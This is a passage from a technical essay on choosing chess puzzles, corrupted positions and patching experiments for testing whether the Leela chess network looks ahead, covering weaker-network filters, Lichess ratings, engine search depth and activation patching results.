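|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 60% | 10% | 360 | 90 | 20% |
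| 90% | 80% | 90 | 20 | 18% |
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 99% | 60% | 9 | 40 | 82% |

The general rule is easiest to write with odds, here the number of calculation puzzles divided by the number of pattern puzzles:

odds after filtering = odds before × (share of calculation puzzles the weaker network fails) / (share of pattern puzzles it fails)

In the first row, the odds that a puzzle requires calculation are 1 to 9 before filtering. The weaker network fails 90% of the calculation puzzles and 10% of the pattern puzzles, so the filter multiplies the odds by 9 and makes them even. A set that is 90% calculation needs odds of 9 to 1, so the filter would have to multiply the original odds by 81. If the weaker network still failed 90% of the calculation puzzles, it would have to solve 98.9% of the pattern puzzles.

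A network as small as Little Demon 2 is unlikely to come close to that, because it can store far fewer patterns than Leela. The 60% in the second row may well be more realistic than the 90% in the first. If Leela calculates at all, and if the weaker network fails calculation puzzles more often than other puzzles, the filter raises the share of calculation puzzles in the dataset but does not remove all the others.

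The filter would leave plenty of puzzles even if Leela never calculated. If the weaker network solves 90% of 1,000 pattern puzzles, 100 survive. All 100 would look difficult and fit the description "solved by the strong network and missed by the weak one". Neither the number of surviving puzzles nor their apparent difficulty is therefore evidence of look-ahead. Critics can add that the selection is adversarial, because it picks puzzles by one network's failures.

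The third and fourth rows show a less obvious problem. Whether a puzzle counts as solved by calculation or by pattern depends on what Leela does, and Leela might calculate even where a simple rule would be enough. Its layers perform the same sequence of operations on every position, so any look-ahead machinery could be active in easy puzzles too. If so, the weaker network would use heuristics to solve many of the puzzles that Leela solves by calculation, and the filter would discard them.

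If the weaker network fails 90% of the puzzles that Leela solves by calculation, then at most 25,000 such puzzles passed the other two rules, because at most 22,500 survived all three. That is 2.8% of the original 900,000. Either Leela rarely calculates on suitable Lichess puzzles, or the weaker network solves a good part of the puzzles on which Leela does calculate, but the filter can't distinguish between these explanations.

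Enrichment is still useful because most of the experiments report averages. Suppose patching the third ply's target square lowers the log odds by 2 in calculation puzzles and has no effect in pattern puzzles. The average reduction over the unfiltered 1,000 puzzles is 0.2, which would be easy to overlook next to the effects of other squares. It rises to 0.4 in a set with 20% calculation puzzles and to 1.0 in the set with half. Researchers should publish the distribution of effects as well as the average, since an average of 1.0 could come from a moderate effect in every puzzle or a large effect in half of them.

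The filter uses only the networks' outputs. Jenner and colleagues never chose a puzzle because the network's activations on it showed signs of look-ahead, and Sandmann and colleagues say the same about both of their datasets. If the filter had used activations, finding look-ahead in the remaining puzzles would have been circular. Because it did not, later experiments can still find look-ahead or fail to find it.

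### Choosing the weaker network

The ideal weaker network would recognize every pattern that Leela does but be unable to look ahead. Any puzzle that Leela solved and this network missed would be strong evidence that Leela looks ahead. No such network is available, and the possible substitutes differ from Leela in more than the ability to look ahead.

Little Demon 2 differs most obviously in size. It takes little compute to run and is probably too small to do much looking ahead, but it also lacks many patterns. A larger network would solve more of the pattern puzzles but might start to look ahead itself. In the last row of the table, the larger network solves 99% of the pattern puzzles and 60% of the calculation puzzles, which leaves a much purer set of only 49. That loss is acceptable with millions of puzzles to start from. However, the remaining calculation puzzles would be the hardest ones,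 and the mechanisms Leela uses on them may not be typical.

The networks' architectures can also affect which puzzles pass the filter. A typical convolutional layer passes information only between adjacent squares, so a network with few layers may be poor at connecting a bishop in one corner with a king in the opposite one. In Leela, an attention head can connect them in a single step. Little Demon 2 might therefore miss a puzzle because the pieces are far apart, even if a simple pattern solves it. A researcher can check for this by comparing the distances between the important pieces in the puzzles that pass the filter and in those that are removed.

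A wide transformer with only two or three layers might come closer to the ideal. It could store many patterns and connect distant squares, but it would have few steps in which to calculate ply by ply. Someone would have to train it, ideally on the same games as Leela, and then test whether it looks ahead anyway.

Another option is to keep the size fixed and vary the training. lczerolens' *Automated Interpretability*, an unfinished tutorial for a software library, loads a strong and a weak Leela network whose names both include "256x19", Leela's usual notation for width and depth. A pair like this avoids differences in size and architecture. However, more training could improve both pattern recognition and look-ahead, so the weaker network may be worse at both.

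Stopping Leela after different layers produces a range of weaker players. Sandmann and colleagues read off the move Leela would choose after each layer and also played these versions against each other. The version that stops after the first layer had a rating of 609. The rating was 993 after layer 5 and 1082 after layer 10, then rose sharply to 1356 after layer 12 and 2268 for the full network. All these players share the same training and most of the same weights. A researcher could filter positions with several of them and see how the surviving set changes.

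Late layers are a poor choice for this. The attention head L12H12 in layer 12 often carries information from the target square of the third ply to that of the first. It could already have contributed to the move read off after that layer, so filtering with that layer could remove puzzles that the network solves by look-ahead. Earlier layers are safer, but their moves may understate what the network has computed by then, because the policy head was trained to read only the final layer. Those moves can also be right for simple reasons. In one mate in two that Sandmann and colleagues present, the winning queen sacrifice already has a probability of 63% after the first layer. That is very early for a three-ply calculation, and the sacrifice is also a capture with check, so a rule of thumb may be enough to explain it.

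An engine with search can also serve as the weaker player. For a test of chess programs, *Diversifying AI* (2023) took the 20,000 highest-rated puzzles in a Lichess dataset, removed those that Stockfish 15 solved with a small search budget, and selected 560 from the rest. This works well for finding puzzles that are hard for engines, but less well for studying look-ahead in a network. Even a small search follows concrete lines, so the filter would remove short combinations that require the kind of calculation researchers hope to find.

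*Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (2025) also looks for puzzles that a strong engine solves and a weak one does not, but expert reviewers found some of the positions in its collection trivial. A weak engine can evidently miss solutions that are easy for a person to find, and a small network probably can too.

Keeping only the puzzles that several weaker networks all miss would make the set depend less on any one network's gaps. In the first example, 90 pattern puzzles and 90 calculation puzzles were left. If a second network solves 90% of those pattern puzzles and 10% of the calculation puzzles, 9 pattern puzzles and 81 calculation puzzles remain, so the set is 90% calculation. This assumes that the second network's failures are independent of the first's, but two small convolutional networks trained on similar games will probably miss many of the same patterns. If the second network solves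 only 30% of the 90 pattern puzzles, 63 remain alongside the 81 calculation puzzles, and the set is only 56% calculation.

It is therefore better to combine different kinds of networks, such as Little Demon 2, a shallow transformer, and one of Leela's early layers. The dataset should list each network's probabilities so that other researchers can check whether a result holds without the puzzles that only Little Demon 2 misses. Those puzzles are the most likely to depend on patterns it was too small to learn.

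## Measuring difficulty by human ratings or engine depth

The weaker-network filter treats a puzzle as hard if one small network misses it. Two other ready-made measures are the puzzle's Lichess rating, which is based on how people do on it, and the depth an engine has to search to find the solution. Each would probably produce a rather different dataset.

### How a puzzle gets its rating

Lichess rates puzzles with Glicko-2, the system it also uses for players. According to Lichess' *new puzzles are here*, every attempt counts as a game between the solver and the puzzle. If the solver succeeds, their rating rises and the puzzle's falls, and the reverse happens if they fail. The puzzle's rating should therefore settle near the rating of players who solve it half the time.

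The older and simpler Elo system has a formula for the chance that a player rated S solves a puzzle rated P:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((P − S)/400))

A player rated 1500 has a 50% chance against a puzzle rated 1500 and about 24% against one rated 1700.

Glicko-2 also tracks the uncertainty of each rating, called the "rating deviation". In *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers*, Miłosz and Kapusta (2024) found that most of 4.2 million Lichess puzzles had deviations between 80 and 90, but that puzzles with few attempts often exceeded 200. The 95% range extends two deviations either side of the rating, so for a puzzle rated 1700 it is 1530 to 1870 with a deviation of 85, and 1300 to 2100 with a deviation of 200. It is therefore better to remove puzzles with high deviations before sorting by rating.

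A larger problem is that the rating reflects everything that makes people fail. A puzzle may be hard because the solution is long, because it is short but starts with a move that looks terrible, or because few solvers have seen the pattern. Lichess doesn't time these attempts, but people hurry anyway, and a careless mistake affects the rating as much as a failure to calculate. Solvers must also find all of their moves, so a puzzle can have a high rating because its fifth ply is difficult, even if the first ply, which the look-ahead experiments study, is obvious.

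Strong players can judge calculation separately from difficulty. In *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), eight titled and expert-level players tried to solve puzzles, then gave each one a score for calculation and another for how well its difficulty suited a given player. The example for a calculation score of 1, presumably the lowest, is a puzzle where Black has to capture on g6 and then finds the solution with a knight move. By that standard, a forced line needs little calculation, yet Jenner and colleagues deliberately select puzzles with obvious replies.

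### Do ratings predict what machines find hard?

Machine-learning researchers have used the ratings as a difficulty scale since at least *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (2021). On average, the ratings track difficulty. When Razlighi and colleagues tested their networks on whole puzzles, the solve rate fell from 89.8% on those rated below 1000 to 3.8% on those rated above 2500.

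In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 1,118 Lichess puzzles, grouped into bands of 200 rating points. The correlation between a band's rating and the models' solve rate was −0.94 for puzzles with one or two solver's turns and −0.996 for those with three to five. However, the solve rate falls more slowly as ratings rise than the Elo formula predicts for a single player.

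| Solver | Effect of 200 extra points on the odds of solving | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Player under the Elo formula | × 0.32 | 24% |
| Language models, one or two turns | × 0.72 | 42% |
| Language models, three to five turns | × 0.45 | 31% |

Some of the difference may come from pooling the models. Gemini 3.5 Flash solves half the puzzles rated about 1980, while the cheaper Flash Lite solves half of those rated about 955. Averaging models that far apart gives a flatter curve than either has alone.

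The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. They compare band averages, which hide how much puzzles with the same rating differ, and the second correlation uses only four bands. Rating is also confounded with length, because every puzzle in the set with one or two turns is rated below 2000 and every longer puzzle is rated above it. Longer puzzles have lower solve rates even if no single ply is harder. For example, a model that finds each ply 80% of the time completes a five-turn puzzle only 33% of the time. Lesort and colleagues found that models were often most accurate on the last ply, after most of the line has been played.

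None of this tests Leela, but a researcher could easily do so by running it on the first ply of puzzles in each rating band, keeping the solution length fixed.

### Predicting the rating of a new position

A new position has no rating until many people have tried it. Miłosz and Kapusta trained a network with the same type of architecture as Leela to predict the rating from the puzzle and its solution. Its average error on 42,000 test puzzles was 218 points. Ratings in their data have a standard deviation of 543, so if they are roughly normal, this is about half the average error of 430 points that would come from guessing the mean every time.

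An error of 218 points is still large. Under the Elo formula, it is the difference between a 50% and a 22% chance of solving a puzzle. Uncertainty in the recorded ratings doesn't explain the error. If it did, about 68% of the predictions would fall within one rating deviation of the recorded value, but only 27% did. Predicted ratings are good enough to sort new positions into easy, medium and hard, but I would not trust them for matching positions closely by difficulty.

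### Why Jenner and colleagues left ratings out

Jenner and colleagues considered using Lichess ratings to measure difficulty. They preferred a weaker network because it is closer to what is difficult for neural networks, avoids human idiosyncrasies, and works in domains where nobody has collected human ratings.

The first reason is the strongest, because people may fail a puzzle by overlooking a long backward bishop move, which need not be hard for a network that processes all 64 squares at once. The second is weaker, because the filter replaces human idiosyncrasies with those of Little Demon 2. The third matters for the method in general but not for chess, where every puzzle in the source has a rating.

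The filter doesn't use human ratings, so they can serve as an independent check. If the patching effect at the third ply's target square increases with rating among the puzzles that passed the filter, then the effect tracks something people also find hard. If it doesn't, the filter may have selected puzzles that are hard only for small networks.

### The depth at which an engine finds the move

Stockfish searches to depth 1, then depth 2, and so on, reporting its top move at each depth. The critical depth is the shallowest depth at which the top move is the same as in the deepest search. Feng and colleagues use a shallow search as a stand-in for intuition, so a move that appears only at high depth should be counter-intuitive.

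Their score combines critical depth with a penalty for captures. Selkee and colleagues write it out in full, where d is the critical depth, up to 50, and v is the value of the piece that the first ply captures:

score = 0.8 × d/50 − 0.1 × v/9

The usual values are 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. A position counts as counter-intuitive if its score is above 0.1.

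If the right move captures a pawn and Stockfish first finds it at depth 20, the score is 0.32 − 0.011, or about 0.31, which passes easily. If the move captures a queen and Stockfish first finds it at depth 5, the score is 0.08 − 0.1 = −0.02, and the position fails. The minimum depths show that the threshold is fairly low when there is no capture.

| First ply captures | Minimum critical depth to pass |
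|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 |
| A pawn | 7 |
| A knight or bishop | 9 |
| A rook | 10 |
| A queen | 13 |

The capture penalty builds an assumption about human players into the measure. Players look at captures first, especially captures of valuable pieces, so a capture seldom surprises them. Finding out whether a network has the same habit requires an experiment, and a dataset that already penalises captures is poorly suited to it.

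Feng and colleagues tuned the weights on 84 hand-picked positions, some counter-intuitive and some not, drawn partly from books on creative chess, and tested them on another 41. They used average precision to measure how well the score ranked the counter-intuitive positions ahead of the others, where 1 is perfect and a random order would get about 0.5 on the test positions. The full score and critical depth alone both got 0.74, so the penalty adds practically nothing and a researcher can leave it out. Adding features from AlphaZero's network and search didn't help either.

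The score is only loosely related to human difficulty. Its correlation with the Lichess rating was 0.34, so it explains about 12% of the variance. An earlier version of the score ignored critical depth and mostly penalised captures, checks and positions where the solver is in check. It was much worse at picking out the hand-chosen positions but somewhat better at ranking puzzles by rating (a rank correlation of 0.41 against 0.29). People may fail puzzles at least as often because the right move is quiet (neither a capture nor a check) as because the solution is deep.

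Critical depth has technical problems too. Stockfish extends some lines and cuts others short, so a depth-20 search doesn't examine every line for 20 plies. Its neural network may also score a position as winning long before the search proves the win. A different version of Stockfish can therefore give a different critical depth. The measure can also mislead because it records only the first depth at which Stockfish chooses the move. If Stockfish chooses a move at depth 2, rejects it at depth 8 and returns to it at depth 20, the critical depth is 2. It would be sensible to also record the depth after which the choice never changes.

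### What generated puzzles reveal about the score

Feng and colleagues built the score to train a puzzle generator. They first trained a transformer on about 4.4 million Lichess puzzles, but only 0.22% of the positions it generated had both a unique solution and a high enough score. They then rewarded it for positions that met both conditions, which raised the share to 2.5%.

Training against a measure is a good way to find its weaknesses. Without safeguards, the generator repeatedly produced the same successful puzzle or crowded the board with pieces. It also found positions where the defender can give a series of meaningless checks, which complicate the position for the engine but don't give a person much more to work out. Such checks can also occur in ordinary games, so researchers who filter Lichess puzzles by depth should look for them.

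Eight strong players then rated 40 puzzles, all of which had met the score's threshold, on a scale from 0 to 3. The ten best generated puzzles, which experienced players had helped choose, averaged 2.12 for counter-intuitiveness and 2.39 for difficulty, while ten from Lichess averaged 1.70 and 2.41. The more surprising puzzles were apparently no harder, though the sample is tiny.

Selkee and colleagues have released their generator, so anyone can now produce positions with chosen themes. In the version that follows themes best, only 0.23% of positions are both unique and counter-intuitive. A million generated positions would still yield 2,300 of these, about a tenth the size of the dataset that Jenner and colleagues used. The generated positions have no human ratings, so researchers must filter them by critical depth or with a weaker network.

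### Where the measures disagree

The knight sacrifice on g6 leads to mate on the third ply, so Stockfish should find the mate well before depth 7, and the position would fail the counter-intuitiveness test. However, the puzzle enters the dataset only if Little Demon 2 misses the sacrifice.

Jenner and colleagues say that the solver typically has two turns in their puzzles. A filter based on critical depth would probably discard many of these, although some may need a deeper search because the gain comes after the recorded line ends. Critical depth is therefore a bad filter for studying how Leela represents the third ply, which is easiest to identify in short combinations.

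A position can also require a deep engine search but be easy for humans. In a well-known attack, White gives up a bishop for the pawn on h7 in front of the castled king, then brings in the knight and queen. Proving that it works can take a long search because the king has several escape routes. Club players know the pattern and often play the sacrifice after checking a few conditions. A network that has seen thousands of these attacks could do the same, with no representation of the final position. The fact that an engine needed a lot of search to find a move therefore doesn't show that Leela needed any. Among composed problems, longer mates were no harder for Leela than shorter ones, which is hard to explain if it works through every ply.

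Of the three measures, only the weaker network is meant to remove patterns directly. But Little Demon 2 may well miss the bishop sacrifice, and the puzzle would then pass both the network filter and the depth filter.

### Choosing a measure

For experiments on a particular future ply, the weaker network is the best filter of the three. Ratings and critical depth are more useful as extra columns in the dataset. Researchers can use them to check whether an effect depends on human difficulty or on depth, and to compare groups of puzzles that match on both.

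Human ratings suit questions about people, such as whether Leela fails on the same puzzles as strong amateurs. Critical depth suits testing whether a single pass of Leela finds moves that a shallow search misses. It could also help researchers study how far ahead Leela looks, if they use long enough solution lines and drop the capture penalty.

Puzzles could be required to pass both the weaker-network filter and the depth filter, but few would remain. About 2% of Lichess puzzles count as counter-intuitive, so if the two filters were independent, roughly 500 of the 22,500 puzzles in the original dataset would pass both. The number may be higher, since both filters select for moves that look bad at first.

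It is better to use both measures to sort puzzles into four groups, by whether the weaker network finds the first ply and whether the critical depth is high, with solution length and Leela's confidence matched across the groups. The deep puzzles whose first ply the weaker network finds may be the most informative. A network that small probably finds the first ply by recognizing a pattern, so Leela could too. If patching the third ply's target square does as much damage in these puzzles as in the deep puzzles that the weaker network misses, then either Leela looks ahead even when pattern recognition would be enough, or the patching effect doesn't depend on calculation.

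## Pairing each puzzle with a slightly changed position

Activation patching needs a second position to copy activations from. Copying changes only the information that differs between the two boards, whereas setting an activation to zero would erase everything Leela stores on the square, including which piece stands there.

The second position therefore determines which mechanisms patching can detect. In the g6 example, if the copy differs on h6 so that the rook no longer gives mate, patching reveals where Leela stores information that depends on h6. If the copy instead has White's knight on the far side of the board, patching mostly reveals where Leela stores the fact that a knight can reach g6. Even if Leela is looking ahead to the mate, only the change on h6 would give evidence of it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives each test item a fixed second input because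 that input "defines the task to a large extent".

Jenner and colleagues first used another puzzle from the dataset as the second position, but the boards differed too much for patching to single out any part of the network. Small changes made by hand worked much better, and they wrote an algorithm to find such changes automatically.

Patching can also run in either direction. Jenner and colleagues copy activations from the corrupted position into the puzzle. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) says this shows which activations are necessary for a behaviour. Copying from the puzzle into the corrupted position shows which ones are sufficient to restore it. The results can differ if, for example, Leela stores the mate on h4 in two places and needs only one. Restoring either one then brings back the sacrifice, even though damaging just one has little effect.

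### The algorithm

Jenner and colleagues make one change at a time to the puzzle. They add a pawn of either colour on an empty square, remove a pawn, or move any other piece to an empty square. They discard illegal boards, such as those where the side not to move is in check.

This usually leaves a few hundred candidates, most of them with a moved piece. A board with 8 pieces and 10 pawns has 46 empty squares, so there are 8 × 46 = 368 ways to move a piece, 10 ways to remove a pawn and at most 92 ways to add one. Under this rule a rook can go from one corner to another, although Cruz describes the moved pieces as slightly shifted.

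The algorithm then narrows down the candidates.

1. Keep a candidate only if Leela now gives the old solution less than 10%.
2. Discard it if the weaker network's log odds for the old solution fall by more than 0.2.
3. Discard it if the solver's probability of winning minus the probability of losing, taken from Leela's value head, rises by more than 0.1.
4. From the rest, choose the candidate that changes the weaker network's move probabilities least, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence.

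The result should be a change that ruins the solution for a reason that affects Leela's output but hardly affects the weaker network's.

Leela gives the solution a probability of at least 50% on the original puzzle, so a drop below 10% on the changed position lowers the log odds by more than 2.2. Replacing all of Leela's activations at once with those from the changed position would therefore have a large effect on every puzzle. Patching one square at a time tests which squares that effect comes from.

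The limit of 0.2 allows the weaker network's odds to shrink by only 18%, so a probability of 4% can fall no lower than 3.3%. Jenner and colleagues noticed that changes beyond this limit often spoil the solution for obvious reasons, such as an enemy pawn attacking the target square.

### A subtle change and an obvious one

The change on h6 in the g6 example is presumably an added pawn, since moving a piece would alter two squares. The knight still gives check from g6, and Black's pawn still has to take it. But the new pawn stands between the rook on h4 and the king on h8, so there is no mate and White has lost a knight for nothing.

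Adding a black pawn on f7, if that square is empty, would spoil the sacrifice much more obviously, because Black could take the knight on g6 with that pawn and keep the h-column closed.

The numbers below are invented. They assume that White's probability of winning minus the probability of losing is 0.80 on the original puzzle.

| Change | Leela's probability for g6 | Change in weaker network's log odds for g6 | Change in win minus loss | Result |
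|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a distant pawn | 85% | 0.0 | 0.00 | Discarded: the sacrifice still works |
| Add a black pawn on f7 | 1% | −1.4 | −0.80 | Discarded: too obvious |
| Put Black's queen where White can take it | 3% | −0.1 | +0.15 | Discarded: White has something better |
| Put a black knight on g2, where it guards h4 | 4% | 0.0 | −0.30 | Kept for the last step |
| Add a black pawn on h6 | 3% | 0.0 | −0.80 | Kept for the last step |

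### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here, p is the weaker network's probability for a move on the original puzzle, q is its probability for the same move on the changed board, and m is the average of the two. Then

divergence = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

where each sum runs over all moves, and a move with probability 0 adds nothing to its sum. The divergence is 0 if the two sets are identical. It reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, if they have no moves in common.

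The average, m, is useful because changing the board also changes which moves are legal. White can capture a knight on g2 only if one is there, so p is 0 for that capture. A simpler measure based on q/p would divide by zero, but m is above zero for every move with nonzero probability on either board.

Suppose the weaker network gives these probabilities, with all remaining moves treated as one to keep the arithmetic short.

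| Board | Knight to g6 | A queen move | Capture on g2 | All other moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle | 4% | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Black pawn on h6 | 4% | 40% | 0% | 56% |
| Black knight on g2 | 4% | 36% | 30% | 30% |

For the pawn on h6, m is 0.45 for the queen move and 0.51 for the other moves. The knight's move to g6 adds nothing because its probability is the same on both boards.

- Sum for the puzzle: 0.50 ln(0.50/0.45) + 0.46 ln(0.46/0.51) = 0.0052
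- Sum for the changed board: 0.40 ln(0.40/0.45) + 0.56 ln(0.56/0.51) = 0.0053

Half of each sum gives a divergence of about 0.005. The same calculation for the knight on g2 gives 0.118, mostly because of the new capture. The algorithm therefore chooses the pawn on h6, even though both changes leave the weaker network's probability for the sacrifice at 4%.

### Boards that could not arise in a game

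A changed board can pass an ordinary legality check even though no game could reach it. One example is a board where the change puts White's bishop on a1 while a white pawn is on b2. The bishop can only enter the corner through b2, and the pawn has never moved from that square. Leela learned from games, so its activations on such a board may be unusual for reasons unrelated to the puzzle. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives tentative evidence of a similar problem in language models, where some ways of corrupting the input seem to cause abnormal behaviour.

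Patching can also produce an unnatural mixture from two natural boards, since the later layers receive one square's activation from one position and the other 63 from another. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the networks that score language models' answers, checks for this by recording the mean and spread of each component's activations on ordinary inputs. By default, it flags a patched activation more than 2 units from the mean, on a scale adjusted for the spread.

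That limit would not work for a whole activation in Leela. These distances grow with the number of dimensions, and a typical activation with 768 numbers would be about √768, or 28, units from the mean. A researcher could instead set the limit so that 99% of activations on ordinary positions fall within it. The layers after the patch are the best place to apply this limit, because the copied activation comes from a normal pass.

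### Changes that create a better move

A change can lower Leela's probability for the old solution without making that solution bad. If the change lets White capture a queen for free, Leela may give the capture a higher probability even though the old sacrifice still wins. Patching would then show where Leela stores information about the capture. The limit on win minus loss is meant to exclude such changes.

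However, this limit excludes no candidates when Leela's evaluation is already close to a certain win. Win minus loss can't exceed 1, so from 0.95 it can rise by only 0.05. This could affect many of the puzzles, since nearly all of them have a winning move. The divergence step helps when the new move is obvious, such as capturing a free queen, because the weaker network's probabilities also change. It helps less when the new move is another combination that the weaker network doesn't find.

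An engine can check whether the old solution still wins in the changed position. If it does, the researcher should discard that position.

### Effects that belong to the changed square

The two inputs differ only at the changed square, or at two squares if a piece has moved. Patching the changed square in the earliest layers is therefore almost the same as giving Leela the corrupted board. Jenner and colleagues expected this and report the changed square separately from the others, as Cruz does for longer lines. If the changed square is also the target square of the third ply, the two effects are inseparable, so it makes sense to leave those pairs out.

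Nearby squares are harder to control for. Leela's activation on h4 may respond to a pawn on h6 because the two squares share a column, whether or not Leela has calculated the rook's move to h4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with control interventions, and a harmless change would be a good control here. If h3 is empty, a researcher can add a white pawn there. This pawn is even closer to h4, but it stands behind the rook, so the mate still works. If patching h4 from this copy also lowers the probability of the sacrifice, the effect doesn't depend on the solution failing.

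The algorithm also doesn't record why the solution fails. A pawn on h6 breaks the line at the third ply because the rook's move is no longer mate, while a pawn on f7 breaks it at the second because Black has a new way to capture. Other changes that pass the rules might spoil only the fifth ply or strengthen an alternative for White. Averaging over all these changes combines results from several different experiments.

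This may explain some of the puzzles in which patching has no visible effect. In *38.3*, a podcast interview, Jenner told Filan (2024) that such puzzles remain even after the filtering. The team looked at some by hand and could explain each one away, but Jenner added that "maybe that shouldn't convince readers".

Labels assigned before the experiment would be more convincing. To assign them, an engine can follow the old solution on each changed board and record the ply at which the solution stops working. If Leela looks ahead, patching the third ply's target square should do more damage when the change breaks the third ply than when it breaks the second.

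### Leela's dependence on earlier positions

Leela's standard input includes the current board position and the seven before it. This is a problem for matched pairs, because a copy with a new pawn on h6 would need a believable history in which that pawn got there. If the copy kept the original history, the pawn would be missing from the earlier positions, and Leela's output might change because of that inconsistency instead of the blocked column.

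Jenner and colleagues tried filling the history with zeros, repeating the current board, and inventing a valid but meaningless sequence. The choice made little difference to Leela's output in most positions but a large difference in some, for reasons they could not identify.

They solved this by finetuning Leela (training the finished network a little further) to give the same output with or without the history. They then left the history out of all their experiments. The finetuned network was as strong as the original, both on the puzzles and in games between the two. Cruz also used the finetuned version.

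The two networks may reach their moves in different ways even if they are equally strong. Jenner and colleagues found that some attention heads still seemed to serve the same function after finetuning, though they describe this as anecdotal. One could test this directly by selecting puzzles where the original network's output barely depends on how the history is filled, then repeating the patching on those puzzles. If patching the same squares affects both networks, the finetuning probably didn't create the effect.

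### The weaker network's blind spots enter twice

Jenner and colleagues used a weaker network, Little Demon 2, to help choose the puzzles and then the changes, because they wanted to find what makes Leela succeed where the weaker network fails. But what Leela has and the weaker network lacks is not necessarily look-ahead.

Suppose Little Demon 2 misses a solution only because White's bishop controls a square near Black's king from the far end of a long diagonal. Moving the bishop off the diagonal ruins the solution but barely changes Little Demon 2's output, so the algorithm is likely to choose that change. Patching will then trace how Leela connects the two ends of the diagonal, a connection that even a simple rule about the current board would need.

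The weaker network's output is also a poor measure of whether a change is subtle. The network gave the solution very little probability, presumably because it had not learned the reasons the solution works. Removing one of those reasons can therefore leave its output unchanged, even if the change would be obvious to any club player. For instance, anyone who knows the g6 sacrifice would see the pawn on h6 immediately.

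### Repeating the experiment with other changes

A researcher can choose the changes at random to test how much it matters that the weaker network, Little Demon 2, is used to select subtle ones. The random changes should still produce legal positions and bring Leela's probability for the solution below 10%, since a smaller drop would leave little effect to locate. If the third ply's target square stands out as much as before, the result doesn't depend on using Little Demon 2 to select the changes.

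A smaller effect would be harder to interpret because random changes include more obvious ones. Many of these probably break the solution at the first or second ply, where looking ahead to the third matters less. It is therefore fairer to compare changes that break the solution at the same ply.

Another good check is to keep the same puzzles but use a different weaker network to choose the changes. If Little Demon 2's trouble with long diagonals produced the original effect, the effect should shrink with a network that lacks that weakness. Ideally, the new network should have a different architecture, because two networks with the same weakness would give similar results even if those results were misleading.

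It would also help to keep several changes for each puzzle instead of only the one with the lowest divergence. With five, researchers could see whether an effect comes from the puzzle or from one particular change. They could also vary the limits of 10%, 0.2 and 0.1. Jenner and colleagues set these by judgement, as they did for the puzzle filter, and call them somewhat arbitrary.

The published dataset should include the changed boards and the probabilities used to choose them. Otherwise, two studies can start from the same 22,500 puzzles but run different experiments because they pair the puzzles with different boards.

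## Testing for look-ahead on the filtered puzzles

Researchers can use a set of hard puzzles and a changed copy of each to test whether Leela uses a future ply to choose the current one. Jenner and colleagues patched activations, blocked connections between squares, and trained a small classifier to predict the third ply from the activations. Each test relies on a different property of the dataset.

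### Taking the squares from the solution

Information about a future ply could be anywhere in Leela's activations. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela stores it on the squares where the ply starts and ends. They based this guess on the policy head, which scores each move using only two activations from the end of the network, one on the move's start square and one on its target square.

The principal variation turns this guess into a prediction about particular squares. In the g6 example, the third ply moves the rook from d4 to h4, so the researcher knows before running the network that those two squares should be unusually important. Without a solution line, they would have to patch every square, see which ones mattered, and then look for a chess explanation, which they would nearly always find with 64 squares and hundreds of chess ideas to choose from.

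### Patching one square at a time

For each puzzle, the team replaced the activation on one square in one layer (numbered 0 to 14) and measured how far the log odds of the correct first ply fell. In the g6 example, the largest effect in an early layer is on h6, where the two boards differ. The largest effect is on h4 in the middle layers and on g6 in the late layers. Averages over the whole dataset follow the same order.

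The effects on h6 and g6 would appear whether or not Leela looks ahead, because all differences between the two passes start at h6 and the policy head reads the knight's move partly from g6. The architecture gives no similar reason to expect an effect on h4, so the effect there is better evidence of look-ahead.

At layer 10, patching the third ply's target square lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average, compared with 0.55 for the other squares. To get the second number, Jenner and colleagues excluded the changed square and the target squares of the first and third plies, took the largest effect among the remaining squares in each puzzle, and averaged these maxima. This makes the comparison a stricter test of their hypothesis, because the competing square is chosen for having the largest effect in that puzzle, while the solution fixes the third ply's target square in advance.

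The margin of error of 0.04 applies only to the average effect. It equals two standard errors, so with 22,500 puzzles the standard deviation of the effect across puzzles is about 0.02 × √22,500 = 3, which is larger than the average effect. In the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that the effects are often large where they exist, with the top move's probability often dropping from 50 or 60% to around 10%.

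The weaker-network filter seems to have helped a lot. Jenner and colleagues first used unfiltered tactical puzzles and got noisy results with small effects. When they discarded the puzzles that the small network could solve, the results became "instantly cleaner". They give no figures for the unfiltered set, but one would expect this improvement if the filter raises the share of puzzles where Leela looks ahead. They also seem to have settled on the filter after seeing results without it, even if they never tuned its thresholds based on results. The 1.88 is therefore an average for a set chosen to bring out the effect, and the average over all Lichess puzzles is probably lower.

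### When the knight sacrifice becomes the first choice

Sandmann and colleagues read off the network's move probabilities after each layer for the same g6 puzzle. In the middle layers, the most probable move is rook to c4, which attacks Black's queen.

| After layer | Knight to g6 | Rook to c4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 10.8% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 35.3% | 1.0% |
| 12 | 53.1% | 0.2% |
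| 13 | 33.2% | 0.3% |
| 14 (final) | 70.7% | 0.2% |

The sacrifice gains most of its probability in layers 11 and 12 and in the final layer. In the patching experiment, the third ply's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first ply's target square matters most after layer 12. This timing is consistent with information about the rook's mate on h4 reaching g6 in these layers and raising the probability of the sacrifice. But this is one puzzle, and a rule about the current board that acts in late layers could produce a similar rise.

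### Blocking one connection between two squares

If information on h4 affects the choice of g6, an attention head has to move it to g6. Each head has a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, and each entry sets how much information moves from one square to another.

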